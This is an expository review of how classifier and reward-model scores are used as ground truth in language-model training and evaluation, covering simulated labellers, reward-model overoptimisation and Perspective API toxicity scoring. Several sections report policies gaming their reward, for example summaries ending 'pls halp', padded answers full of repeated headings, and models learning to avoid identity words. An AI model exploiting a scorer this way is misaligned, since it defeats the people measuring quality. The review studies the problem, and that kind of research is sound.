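The film-review task has become a standard test, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still uses the same model, classifier and kind of frontier. Later papers that treat the classifier's score as the truth differ a good deal in the claims they base on it.

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a sentiment classifier as the labeller to test a new way of estimating how often one policy's outputs beat another's. The method uses a model of the labeller's preferences and a model of the reference policy, which wrote the training examples. According to their theory, the estimate should converge on the right answer if either model is correct. To test this, they needed to know the right answer, which people could not have given them but which they could compute from the classifier as 0.681.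 They then replaced the preference model with random numbers, or the reference policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both. Over 500 simulations, the error became small if at least one input was correct and stayed large if both were wrong. The classifier's accuracy at recognising sentiment did not matter, because its own preferences defined the right answer. For summaries and dialogue, where no such answer was available, Xu and colleagues used language-model judges.

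*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) introduces ODPO, a method that depends more on its judge than DPO does. DPO uses only the order of two outputs. ODPO also uses the gap between their scores, and requires the policy to favour the better output by a margin that grows with that gap. In the film-review experiment, one classifier labelled the pairs, set the margins and scored the results. The reward ran from 0 to 0.5 for reviews it classified as negative and from 1.5 to 2 for those it classified as positive, so the margins, unlike the order alone, indicated which pairs had one review on each side of the classifier's boundary.

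Amini and colleagues calculated the share of points on the combined frontier that belonged to each method. ODPO had all of them with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66% with 7,500. This is decent evidence that score sizes help a policy optimise the score. However, the two methods were not given the same information, and the share of frontier points does not measure how far apart the methods are.

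In the same paper's summarisation test, the margins came from human quality ratings and GPT-4 was the judge. ODPO beat DPO in 48% to 62% of comparisons, depending on how random the sampling was, and in about 54% on average. The figure for each level of randomness comes from 100 prompts, so its standard error is about five points. ODPO's lead was less striking here than in the film-review test, where the classifier had an extra role, but the tasks and measures differ too much to say how much of the film-review result came from that role.

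*PITA* (2025), which steers a model while it generates text, also uses one sentiment classifier both to choose the preferred outputs and to score the results. But it handles the difference in information between methods better, because it claims first place only among those that learn from preferences and treats those with access to the true reward separately.

Other papers have tried to make the simulated labeller more like a person. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds random Gumbel noise to the classifier's scores before choosing the highest. Amini and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise makes choices between two outputs follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. With scores running from −1 to 1, the simulated labeller prefers the best possible review to the worst possible one only 88% of the time, and it can also reject both.

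*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) simulates a majority that cares only about brevity and a minority whose "gold score" is 70% sentiment and 30% brevity. This simulation can test whether a method serves a minority whose preferences are known, but it can't show that any real minority has such preferences.

Frontiers are hard to compare across these papers because the papers report KL differently. Rafailov and colleagues added up the KL over the whole output, while *PITA* reports it per token, and a drift of 0.03 nats per token comes to 1.8 nats over a 60-token review. Even within one paper, a frontier may not show which method is better. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026), one version of a method for steering a model reached a reward of 0.9405 at 0.0279 nats per token, and another reached 0.9453 at 0.0332. Because the second version scored higher but also drifted further, the researchers declined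 to say which would be better at equal KL.

### Do rankings in simulation carry over to people?

A simulation could be wrong about how much people like each policy and still rank training methods correctly. Researchers could then choose a method cheaply in simulation and retrain it on human labels. *AlpacaFarm* tested this by running the same methods twice, once with simulated annotators as both labellers and judges and once with crowdworkers in both roles, and measuring win rates against OpenAI's Davinci003.

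| Method | Win rate in simulation | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ outputs) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred output of each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. The paper's headline figure is 0.98, but that includes models the developers did not train, such as GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA 7B. For those models only the judge changed, and many of the gaps were so wide that any sensible judge would detect them.

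Even the 0.94 figure is based on only six methods, and two of those are supervised models that use no preference data. Human and simulated annotators ranked the other four in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The simulation could not reliably separate the top two, since their win rates differ by 1.8 points and each has a standard error of about that size. The developers also skipped the human evaluation for two other methods that had done poorly in development, so the test could not show whether the simulation underrated them. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators both preferred longer answers, which may explain some of the agreement.

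This is still much better evidence than most simulations have, and it wasn't very expensive. The human training labels cost $3,000, and evaluating each model cost $242. But it covers only one 7-billion-parameter base model and fairly simple, single-turn instructions. The best training settings, such as the suitable range for the KL penalty, also differed between simulated and human feedback.

The scores of individual policies did not carry over from simulation to people. The developers showed people the outputs of the PPO policy they had trained in simulation. Simulated annotators had scored it ten points above the supervised model it started from (46.8% against 36.7%), while people scored it slightly below (43% against 44%). PPO ranks first in both columns of the table, but its 55% with people comes from a separate policy trained on human choices.

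A simulator that agrees with people more often is not necessarily better at ranking methods. *AlpacaFarm* used a pool of 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human inconsistency. With human labels, optimising too far made the policies worse, and the noisy pool reproduced this decline. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people more often than the pool did, but when the developers used it instead, the decline disappeared and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, which strongly contradicts the human results. The developers suspected that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which a policy can then exploit.

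The noisy pool was the more realistic simulator and the better one for choosing a method, but the more consistent single GPT-4 prompt was better for training a policy to use directly. When people judged the outputs, PPO trained on the single prompt won 50% of the time, seven points more than PPO trained on the pool.

None of this validates the film-review task, which has a different kind of judge and a much narrower idea of quality. Other results provide at least a partial check on its comparison of DPO and PPO. DPO's frontier was far ahead on film reviews, and in the same paper, people preferred its summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In the *AlpacaFarm* simulation, the two methods tied at 46.8%, and the developers did not run DPO with human labels.

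## How far do reward-model scores drift from human preference during training?

One way to test whether a reward model still matches human preference is to train a policy against it to varying degrees and ask people whether the outputs keep improving. Stiennon and colleagues did this with summaries of Reddit posts in 2020.

### When people did the checking

They used PPO to train a range of policies against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, an earlier version of the one behind their main results, and varied the KL penalty $\beta$. The drift is quite sensitive to $\beta$. In three of these policies, a $\beta$ of 0.10 produced 3.8 nats of KL divergence, 0.07 produced 9.4, and 0.05 produced 19. Labellers then compared summaries from each policy with the human-written ones.

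Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation against the reward model. With further optimisation, their preference fell short of the reward model's predictions and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

Most samples from a policy at about 250 nats complain that somebody is "stubbornly" doing something, mention a failed compromise followed by three question marks, and end with "pls halp". They are misspelt and full of swearing, but they still convey the gist of the post.

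Another test suggests where the plea for help came from. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two times in three, while a 6.7-billion-parameter one did so only one time in four. Many Reddit posts do ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned a pattern that is usually right, and training then took it to an absurd extreme.

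The policies behind the paper's main results stayed far below this, at 18 nats for the smaller one and 14 for the larger. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and the larger policy's about 70% of the time. The final reward models were also trained on about 12,000 comparisons that included summaries from policies trained against the earlier version, so their training data already contained some summaries that exploited that version's errors.

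Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often automatic scores matched labellers' choices between two summaries from the same policy. For ROUGE, a standard metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, agreement fell from about 57% before preference training to about 50%, or chance level, on summaries from the tuned policy. The larger reward model's agreement fell from 70% to 62%.

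That drop probably overstates the drift. Labellers agreed with one another 60% of the time on the tuned policy's summaries (with a standard error of six points), down from 71%, so the choices seem to have become harder. The smaller reward model was not used to train this policy, yet its agreement with labellers fell even more than the larger one's, from 67.5% to 57.4%. Comparisons within a single policy also cannot reveal an error that raises the scores of all its outputs equally.

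One error the team identified was a bias towards length. They had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model and other labellers rated the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model rated it higher 62.6% of the time, and the other labellers did so 76.4% of the time. The paper's appendix gives these figures as 66.0% and 76.2%. When the edit made the summary longer, the two rates in the appendix were almost equal, at 89.2% and 88.6%.

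The tuned policies wrote longer summaries. After a statistical adjustment for length, people's preference for the larger policy fell from about 70% to about 65%, so length accounts for some but not all of the gain.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Tracing these curves in detail would require very many human labels, because the differences are small and each curve needs many points. Gao and colleagues therefore used the 6-billion-parameter gold reward model instead.

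They sampled pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions and always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy with either best-of-$n$ or PPO, and scored the policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

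The proxy score kept climbing throughout. Two formulas fitted the rise and fall of the gold score well, one for best-of-$n$ and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bo}n} - \beta_{\text{bo}n}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

$R$ is the average gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Gao and colleagues take the square root because KL behaves like a squared distance. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls how quickly the gold score rises, and $\beta$ controls how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient.) Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the optimisation method and on the proxy's size and training data.

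The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the original data would be weak evidence for them. However, they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results only up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted the new results when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula must fail near $d = 0$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

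They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It grows roughly in proportion to $d$, but a straight line fitted to the early part predicts the later part poorly. This makes it harder to correct a circular evaluation by calculation, since such an evaluation provides only the proxy score.

### One curve, computed

Suppose that $\alpha_{\text{bo}n} = 1$, $\beta_{\text{bo}n} = 0.25$, and the proxy score is $1.2d$. These numbers are invented, but the gold curve has the shape that Gao and colleagues found.

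| $n$ | KL (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score | Gold as a share of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 67% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.63 | 0.90 | 55% |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.92 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.80 | 0.66 | 17% |

The gold score reaches its maximum of $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1$ where the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, or 4 nats. The proxy score has no such peak. Best-of-60,000 has only a slightly higher gold score than best-of-4, but its proxy score is four times as high. A team that used the proxy as its judge would rank best-of-60,000 well above best-of-16, even though best-of-16 has the higher gold score.

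For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.4$, the peak score is 1.79, at a KL of 20 nats. Reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-$n$ both to improve a policy and to degrade it, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

Best-of-$n$ and PPO look more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL. Stiennon and colleagues had already found, similarly, that human labellers rated policies from the two methods about equally when their average rewards were equal.

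### What moves the peak

Larger proxies can withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues could fit their reinforcement learning results with the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, and only $\beta$ shrank as the proxies grew. They take this to mean that larger reward models are more robust to answers unlike their training data, because they attribute most of the decline to extremal failures.

More comparisons also help, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data made almost no difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

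Policy size had little effect on how far the proxy score drifted from the gold score. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

The KL penalty acted like early stopping. Penalised policies followed the same curve of gold score against KL but stopped at a lower KL, so the penalty could prevent a policy from passing the peak but did not increase the peak's height.

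### The gold model is a classifier too

The gap between proxy and gold scores does not measure the gold model's own errors. If the gold model overrates confident-sounding answers, every proxy trained on its labels will overrate them too, and both scores will rise as the policy learns to sound confident. The experiment could not detect this problem, though people would see it. The proxies in this study also had the same architecture as the gold model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that strong correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real labellers.

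One of their examples shows a probable error by the gold model. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model gave it 0.48. The best of 30,000 defined a pothole as a structural vulnerability, and the gold model gave it 0.55, although it is a worse answer. The researchers included the example to show that single prompts do not follow the smooth average trend.

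If the gold model shares some of the proxy's errors, real quality will probably peak earlier than the gold score and fall further. This strengthens the evidence that quality declines but makes the measured size of the decline less reliable. Lambert also describes a milder kind of overoptimisation, in which a model becomes wordy, flattering or rigid without any measurable reward hacking.

A simulation could also err in the other direction, because real labellers might value improvements that a reward model cannot represent. But the 2020 experiment with human labellers showed the same rise and fall, which is the best evidence that the pattern is not an artefact of treating a classifier as the truth. That experiment covered only one task and one main series of policies, and it cannot confirm the formulas.

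### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods overoptimise even though they have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the preference pairs) and seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

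Win rates rose and then fell as the policies drifted further. Runs with a loose constraint often peaked after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Because the decline can begin before the policy has seen every example once, ordinary memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

The paper's explanation is that preference pairs constrain only the outputs they contain. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference model, with one labeller preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of those two answers and is lowest when they are equally likely. A policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 5%, 5% and 90%, even though nobody has evaluated the third answer. In a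 small artificial task, all three methods moved probability onto outputs that were not in the data.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore do not establish which formula describes the rise and fall in win rates.

The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Penalising length changed the curve, but it still rose and then fell. When drift was small, the 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse with the penalty than without it, so the policies were not exploiting length alone.

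Among DPO models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between win rate and how often a model's implicit reward, the scaled log ratio in DPO's formula, agrees with held-out human choices. The training loss was no more informative. Their results rely on GPT-4 as the judge, but GPT-4 had not supplied the preference labels, so the evaluation was not circular in the most direct way.

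### The same pattern in newer work

Training with rubrics has become a common alternative to training a reward model. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a given prompt, and a language model checks which ones the answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o mini to score answers during training. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on separate benchmarks and had the answers graded by both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company.

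On the medical benchmark, Claude's and GPT-4o mini's scores for the largest policy rose together until about step 240. Claude's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 72%. Claude's score fell much more steeply in science, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then, all the science answers ran to the maximum length, and many late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

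Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, because it would shift a curve up or down without bending it. A bias that grew as the policy changed could bend it, and they did not use human raters to rule this out, though the headings and placeholder lists suggest that the decline was real. Both judges also graded against the same written criteria, so neither score would reflect a fault that the criteria left out.

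Their remedy was to ignore a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick raised the score every time. In science, this reduced the largest policy's fall from 21.5 points to 16.4.

Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh outputs. Gao and colleagues calculated what their formula would imply if a team split the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

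$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k)$$

This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances of successive rounds can be summed. The benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, $k$, so a second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$ to the gold score and a fourth adds $0.29\,\beta d$.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and a 410-million-parameter policy. The most reliable approach was to pool the comparisons from all rounds and restart the policy from the reference model each time. The gap between proxy and gold scores then narrowed with every round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. First-round policies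 collapsed to negative gold scores beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence, but this no longer happened in later rounds.

Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to what the formula assumes, but it worked badly because policies that had already overoptimised seldom recovered. The simulation does not quite test the formula, because each round was long enough to overoptimise by itself, whereas the formula describes dividing one long run into short ones.

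### Where does light optimisation end?

A circular score can still indicate real improvement. In every experiment described here, quality improved at first under at least some settings, usually along with the score. In the computed curve, nearly three-quarters of the measured gain is real at best-of-2, and two-thirds at best-of-4. A team that optimises lightly and reports a modest gain on its own reward model has probably improved its policy.

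Neither the score nor the KL divergence is enough to tell whether the optimisation was light. The 2020 summarisation policies were still good at 14 to 18 nats, while the best-of-$n$ curve above peaks at 4, and a different reward model or method would move the peak again. There may not even be a peak. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains, an imperfect scorer can also lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. For example, a scorer that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-$n$ does no harm.

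To find the limit, a team needs people, or at least a judge that does not share the scorer's errors, to rate quality at several strengths of optimisation. Fitting the formula to a few lightly optimised policies could reduce the number of ratings needed, but would give only a rough estimate. In the computed curve, the bend lowers the gold score at best-of-4 by only 0.16, from 0.80 to 0.64, and even a small error in measuring it would move the predicted peak considerably.

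Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to predict the human curve before any optimisation takes place. They start with a fixed set of texts that several people have rated, and calculate how the average human rating would change if texts with higher proxy scores became more common. For small shifts, they prove that the gain is approximately

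$$A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B\,\mathrm{KL}$$

which has the same form as the best-of-$n$ formula, with $A$ in the place of $\alpha$ and $B$ in the place of $-\beta$. $A$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings, multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratings. $B$ describes how the curve starts to bend, and correlation alone does not determine it. (It is zero if scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, as in the earlier noise model.) Two proxies can therefore correlate equally well with people and still produce different gains when a team optimises against them.

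The researchers estimated $A$ and $B$ on 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest. At a KL of 0.10, their predictions for one set of human-rated summaries were off by 0.017 on average, while the actual gain averaged 0.215. Leaving out $B$ raised the error to 0.031. Including $B$ improved predictions similarly for translations and for a GPT-4o judge, but the improvement for stories was smaller and less certain.

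The method needs at least two ratings per text, so a team with 300 rated texts would have to buy 300 more ratings. Even then, $B$ is hard to estimate precisely. In 25% to 53% of the random splits, depending on the dataset, its uncertainty interval included zero, so those splits did not establish that the curve bent.

The main limitation is that Choi and colleagues checked the forecasts mostly up to 0.10 nats of KL, while even best-of-2 normally uses about 0.19. They also tried a small DPO run within roughly that range, using one reward model to supply the training preferences and another to measure the result. The estimated gain was only about half of what an ideal reweighting of the same candidate answers would have achieved at the same KL. So human ratings can now predict the start of the curve fairly well, but ordinary fine-tuning goes much further along it.

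## What happened when one toxicity classifier filtered, trained and graded language models?

In most of the experiments so far, one team built its own scorer and could study how far the scores drifted from human judgement. Research on toxic language came to rely on a single outside scorer, Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered free since 2017. News publishers use it to moderate comments, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Researchers have used it to filter training data, to reward language models during fine-tuning, and to grade the resulting models.

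### The score and the test built on it

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The classifier learned from labelled comments on Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is toxic. A score of 0.9 therefore indicates more certainty than a score of 0.6, but not necessarily a worse insult. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the labelling instructions accepted either.

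Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, turned this score into the standard test for language models. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model under test continues the first half 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores the continuations. If $s(y_i)$ is the score of the $i$-th continuation, the two measures are

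$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \text{average over prompts of } \max_{i \le 25} s(y_i)$$

$$\text{probability of toxicity} = \text{share of prompts for which } \max_{i \le 25} s(y_i) \ge 0.5$$

When the prompt itself scored below 0.5, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 0.48.

Both measures depend on the worst of 25 outputs, so they make rare events look common. If all prompts were equally risky, a probability of toxicity of 0.48 would mean only 2.6% of individual outputs crossed the threshold. And if the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless outputs, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a probability of toxicity of 0.22. Taking the highest of 25 scores is a form of best-of-$n$, so it favours outputs whose toxicity the classifier overrates.

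Three of the researchers also judged some texts themselves. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs. The gap could be chance with samples this small, but a real drop would not be surprising, since the classifier was built for comments written by people.

### Training on the judge's own scores

The test was circular for domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), because Perspective both selected the training data and scored the result. To make GPT-2 less toxic, Gehman and colleagues trained it further on about 150,000 documents from the lowest 2% of Perspective's toxicity scores. By Perspective's scoring, the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts then fell from 0.48 to 0.23. The researchers cautioned that Perspective's biases limit what anyone can conclude about a detoxification method.

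*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used Perspective more directly, as the reward. The method sorts the model's continuations into five groups by Perspective score and puts a token for the group in front of each one. The model then learns to imitate the text in every group, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. At test time, the researchers supply the token for the least toxic group. They also used Perspective to evaluate the outputs, but had people compare outputs too.

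The table gives the results for prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. DExperts steers a model's word choices with two helper models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. Quark's probability of toxicity was 0.035.

| Compared with Quark | Probability of toxicity, by Perspective | People rated Quark less toxic | People rated the other less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 0.520 | 21% | 7% |
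| DAPT | 0.360 | 12% | 12% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 14% | 10% |
| PPO, rewarded by Perspective | 0.044 | 12% | 12% |

The paper's text says people rated Quark's outputs less toxic than those of every other method, but its table shows ties with DAPT and PPO. By Perspective's measure, DAPT was ten times as likely as Quark to produce at least one toxic output in 25 attempts.

The tie with DAPT is weaker evidence of inflation than it seems, because people compared ordinary outputs, not the worst of 25. If all prompts were equally risky, Perspective's figures would mean that about 1.8% of DAPT's individual outputs were toxic, against 0.14% of Quark's. Most pairs would then contain no toxic output, and a comparison based on 100 prompts could easily miss the difference. On a second set of prompts, from a creative-writing forum, people did favour Quark over DAPT (16% to 10%) and PPO (15% to 8%).

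In the paper's sentiment experiments, where the same sentiment classifier supplied the reward and judged the results, people agreed with the classifier that Quark did better than every rival. For example, when the task was to make text more positive, they preferred Quark to DExperts 32% to 18%. The human checks therefore support the claim that Quark reduces toxicity and changes sentiment, but not the size of its lead over DAPT. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their models inherit Perspective's biases.

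### One classifier for the data, another for the outputs

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind carried out a more thorough human check in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on a large web corpus after removing documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. They said they chose Perspective for this step because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation, which made the design circular.

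A second method filters a model's outputs as it generates them. To avoid using the same classifier for both filtering and grading, they filtered with a separate one, based on a small language model called BERT and trained on a public set of labelled comments. The system generates up to four continuations and stops at the first with a BERT toxicity score below 0.01. If none qualifies, it returns the one with the lowest score. A third method, PPLM, shifts the model's internal activations towards text that another classifier scores as non-toxic.

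| Model | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training data filtered by Perspective at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Outputs filtered by BERT | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Filtering the data with the BERT classifier lowered Perspective's toxicity scores more than filtering it with Perspective did. The improvement therefore can't come only from using one classifier as both filter and judge, although two classifiers trained on online comments may well make some of the same mistakes.

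With scores this low, the team doubted that further reductions would mean much, so they had people rate 300 samples for each setting. At least three raters from a pool of 49 judged each sample. Most outputs of the treated models had low scores, so the team included more of the high-scoring ones and then weighted the ratings to correct for this. According to the raters, the methods did reduce toxicity, and a model with a lower average Perspective score usually had a lower average human toxicity rating too.

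But Perspective's highest scores became increasingly unreliable with stronger detoxification. Among outputs it scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic ones than expected from the scores, and after strong detoxification most of these outputs were false positives.

This would probably have happened even if training had not exploited the classifier at all. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose the scores were perfectly accurate on such a dataset, and that the classifier separates toxic from harmless text equally well elsewhere. If a share $p$ of the texts is toxic, the odds that a text with score $s$ really is toxic are

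$$\frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 0.9 then means a 90% chance of toxicity when half the texts are toxic, 69% when a fifth are, and only 16% when one in fifty is. As detoxification makes toxic texts rarer, a high score therefore becomes weaker evidence that a text is toxic.

False positives also make a detoxified model look worse than it is. To inflate the result, the classifier would have to miss toxic outputs. The fall in the human ratings suggests that it didn't do this on a large scale, but the check oversampled outputs with high scores, so it was better suited to finding false positives than missed toxic outputs.

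### What the classifier got wrong

Welbl and colleagues found that terms for identity groups were disproportionately common among the false positives. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Jigsaw's own researchers had reported this weakness in 2018, noting that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores.

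At this stage, a team could lower its score further by teaching the model to avoid the word, but this would benefit nobody. Filtering the training data has a similar effect, because the model learns less about topics and dialects that the classifier tends to flag. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering made models worse at predicting every kind of text they tested, but more so for text about women than for text about men, and more so for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English (their term for a dialect associated with white Americans). The most strictly filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. These losses do not affect the toxicity score, because Perspective rates only the text a model writes.

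They also used tweets in the two dialects as prompts, and the classifier and people seemed to disagree about the results. For the standard model, Perspective put the probability of toxicity at 0.72 after African-American English prompts and 0.59 after white-aligned ones. Filtering lowered these to 0.22 and 0.14, so a gap remained. Human raters, who judged 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect, found hardly any gap. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.11 and 0.10 for the standard model, and 0.02 and 0.04 for the filtered one.

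Welbl and colleagues present this as a limitation of automatic evaluation. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the two measures are on different scales. If all prompts are equally risky, 0.72 and 0.59 correspond to about 5.0% and 3.5% of individual outputs. The human averages have standard errors of two to four points, which are too large to rule out a 1.5-point difference. Perspective's scores for text written by people are better evidence of dialect bias. Gehman and colleagues found that their prompts' scores rose with the estimated likelihood that the prompt was in African-American English, though the correlation was weak (0.16).

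### The judge changed without notice

Unlike a fixed reward model, an online classifier can change between studies because its owner can replace the underlying model. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such changes by rescoring old texts with Perspective.

In February 2023 they rescored the prompts in the 2020 dataset *RealToxicityPrompts*. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. They reported a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, although the counts in their own table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the most toxic quarter of the scale, only about 5,000 remained there.

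Many of the changes were improvements. The toxicity score fell from 0.87 to 0.01 for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and from 0.78 to 0.02 for a question about developing an "IoT" (internet-connected) product. The new version also detected several inventive compound swearwords that the old one had missed. But even an improved classifier spoils a comparison if one method was scored with the old version and the other with the new one.

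Researchers often made that kind of comparison because copying a published score is easier than rerunning someone else's method. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the text was unchanged, and they found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. The UDDIA team had copied the older methods' scores from a 2021 paper, and those scores did not all shift equally when the outputs were rescored. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA now looked worse than when it was published, and DAPT looked better.

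The same problem affects *Quark*. Lu and colleagues scored their own outputs between January and May 2022 but took the scores for GPT-2, DAPT and DExperts from that 2021 paper. If Perspective had started giving the same text lower toxicity scores by then, part of Quark's lead over those methods came from that change. Its much narrower lead over PPO is more reliable because the team ran that baseline themselves.

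Rankings also changed on HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares many language models. HELM adds models over time, so its toxicity scores came from different dates. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, the share of outputs classified as toxic, 13 models had a new value and 24 had a new rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

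Many models in the lower part of the table had nearly the same score, so small changes were enough to reorder them. The models with the least toxic outputs stayed near the top. A reader who wanted to avoid the worst models could therefore have been misled, but one looking for the least toxic would have made much the same choice.

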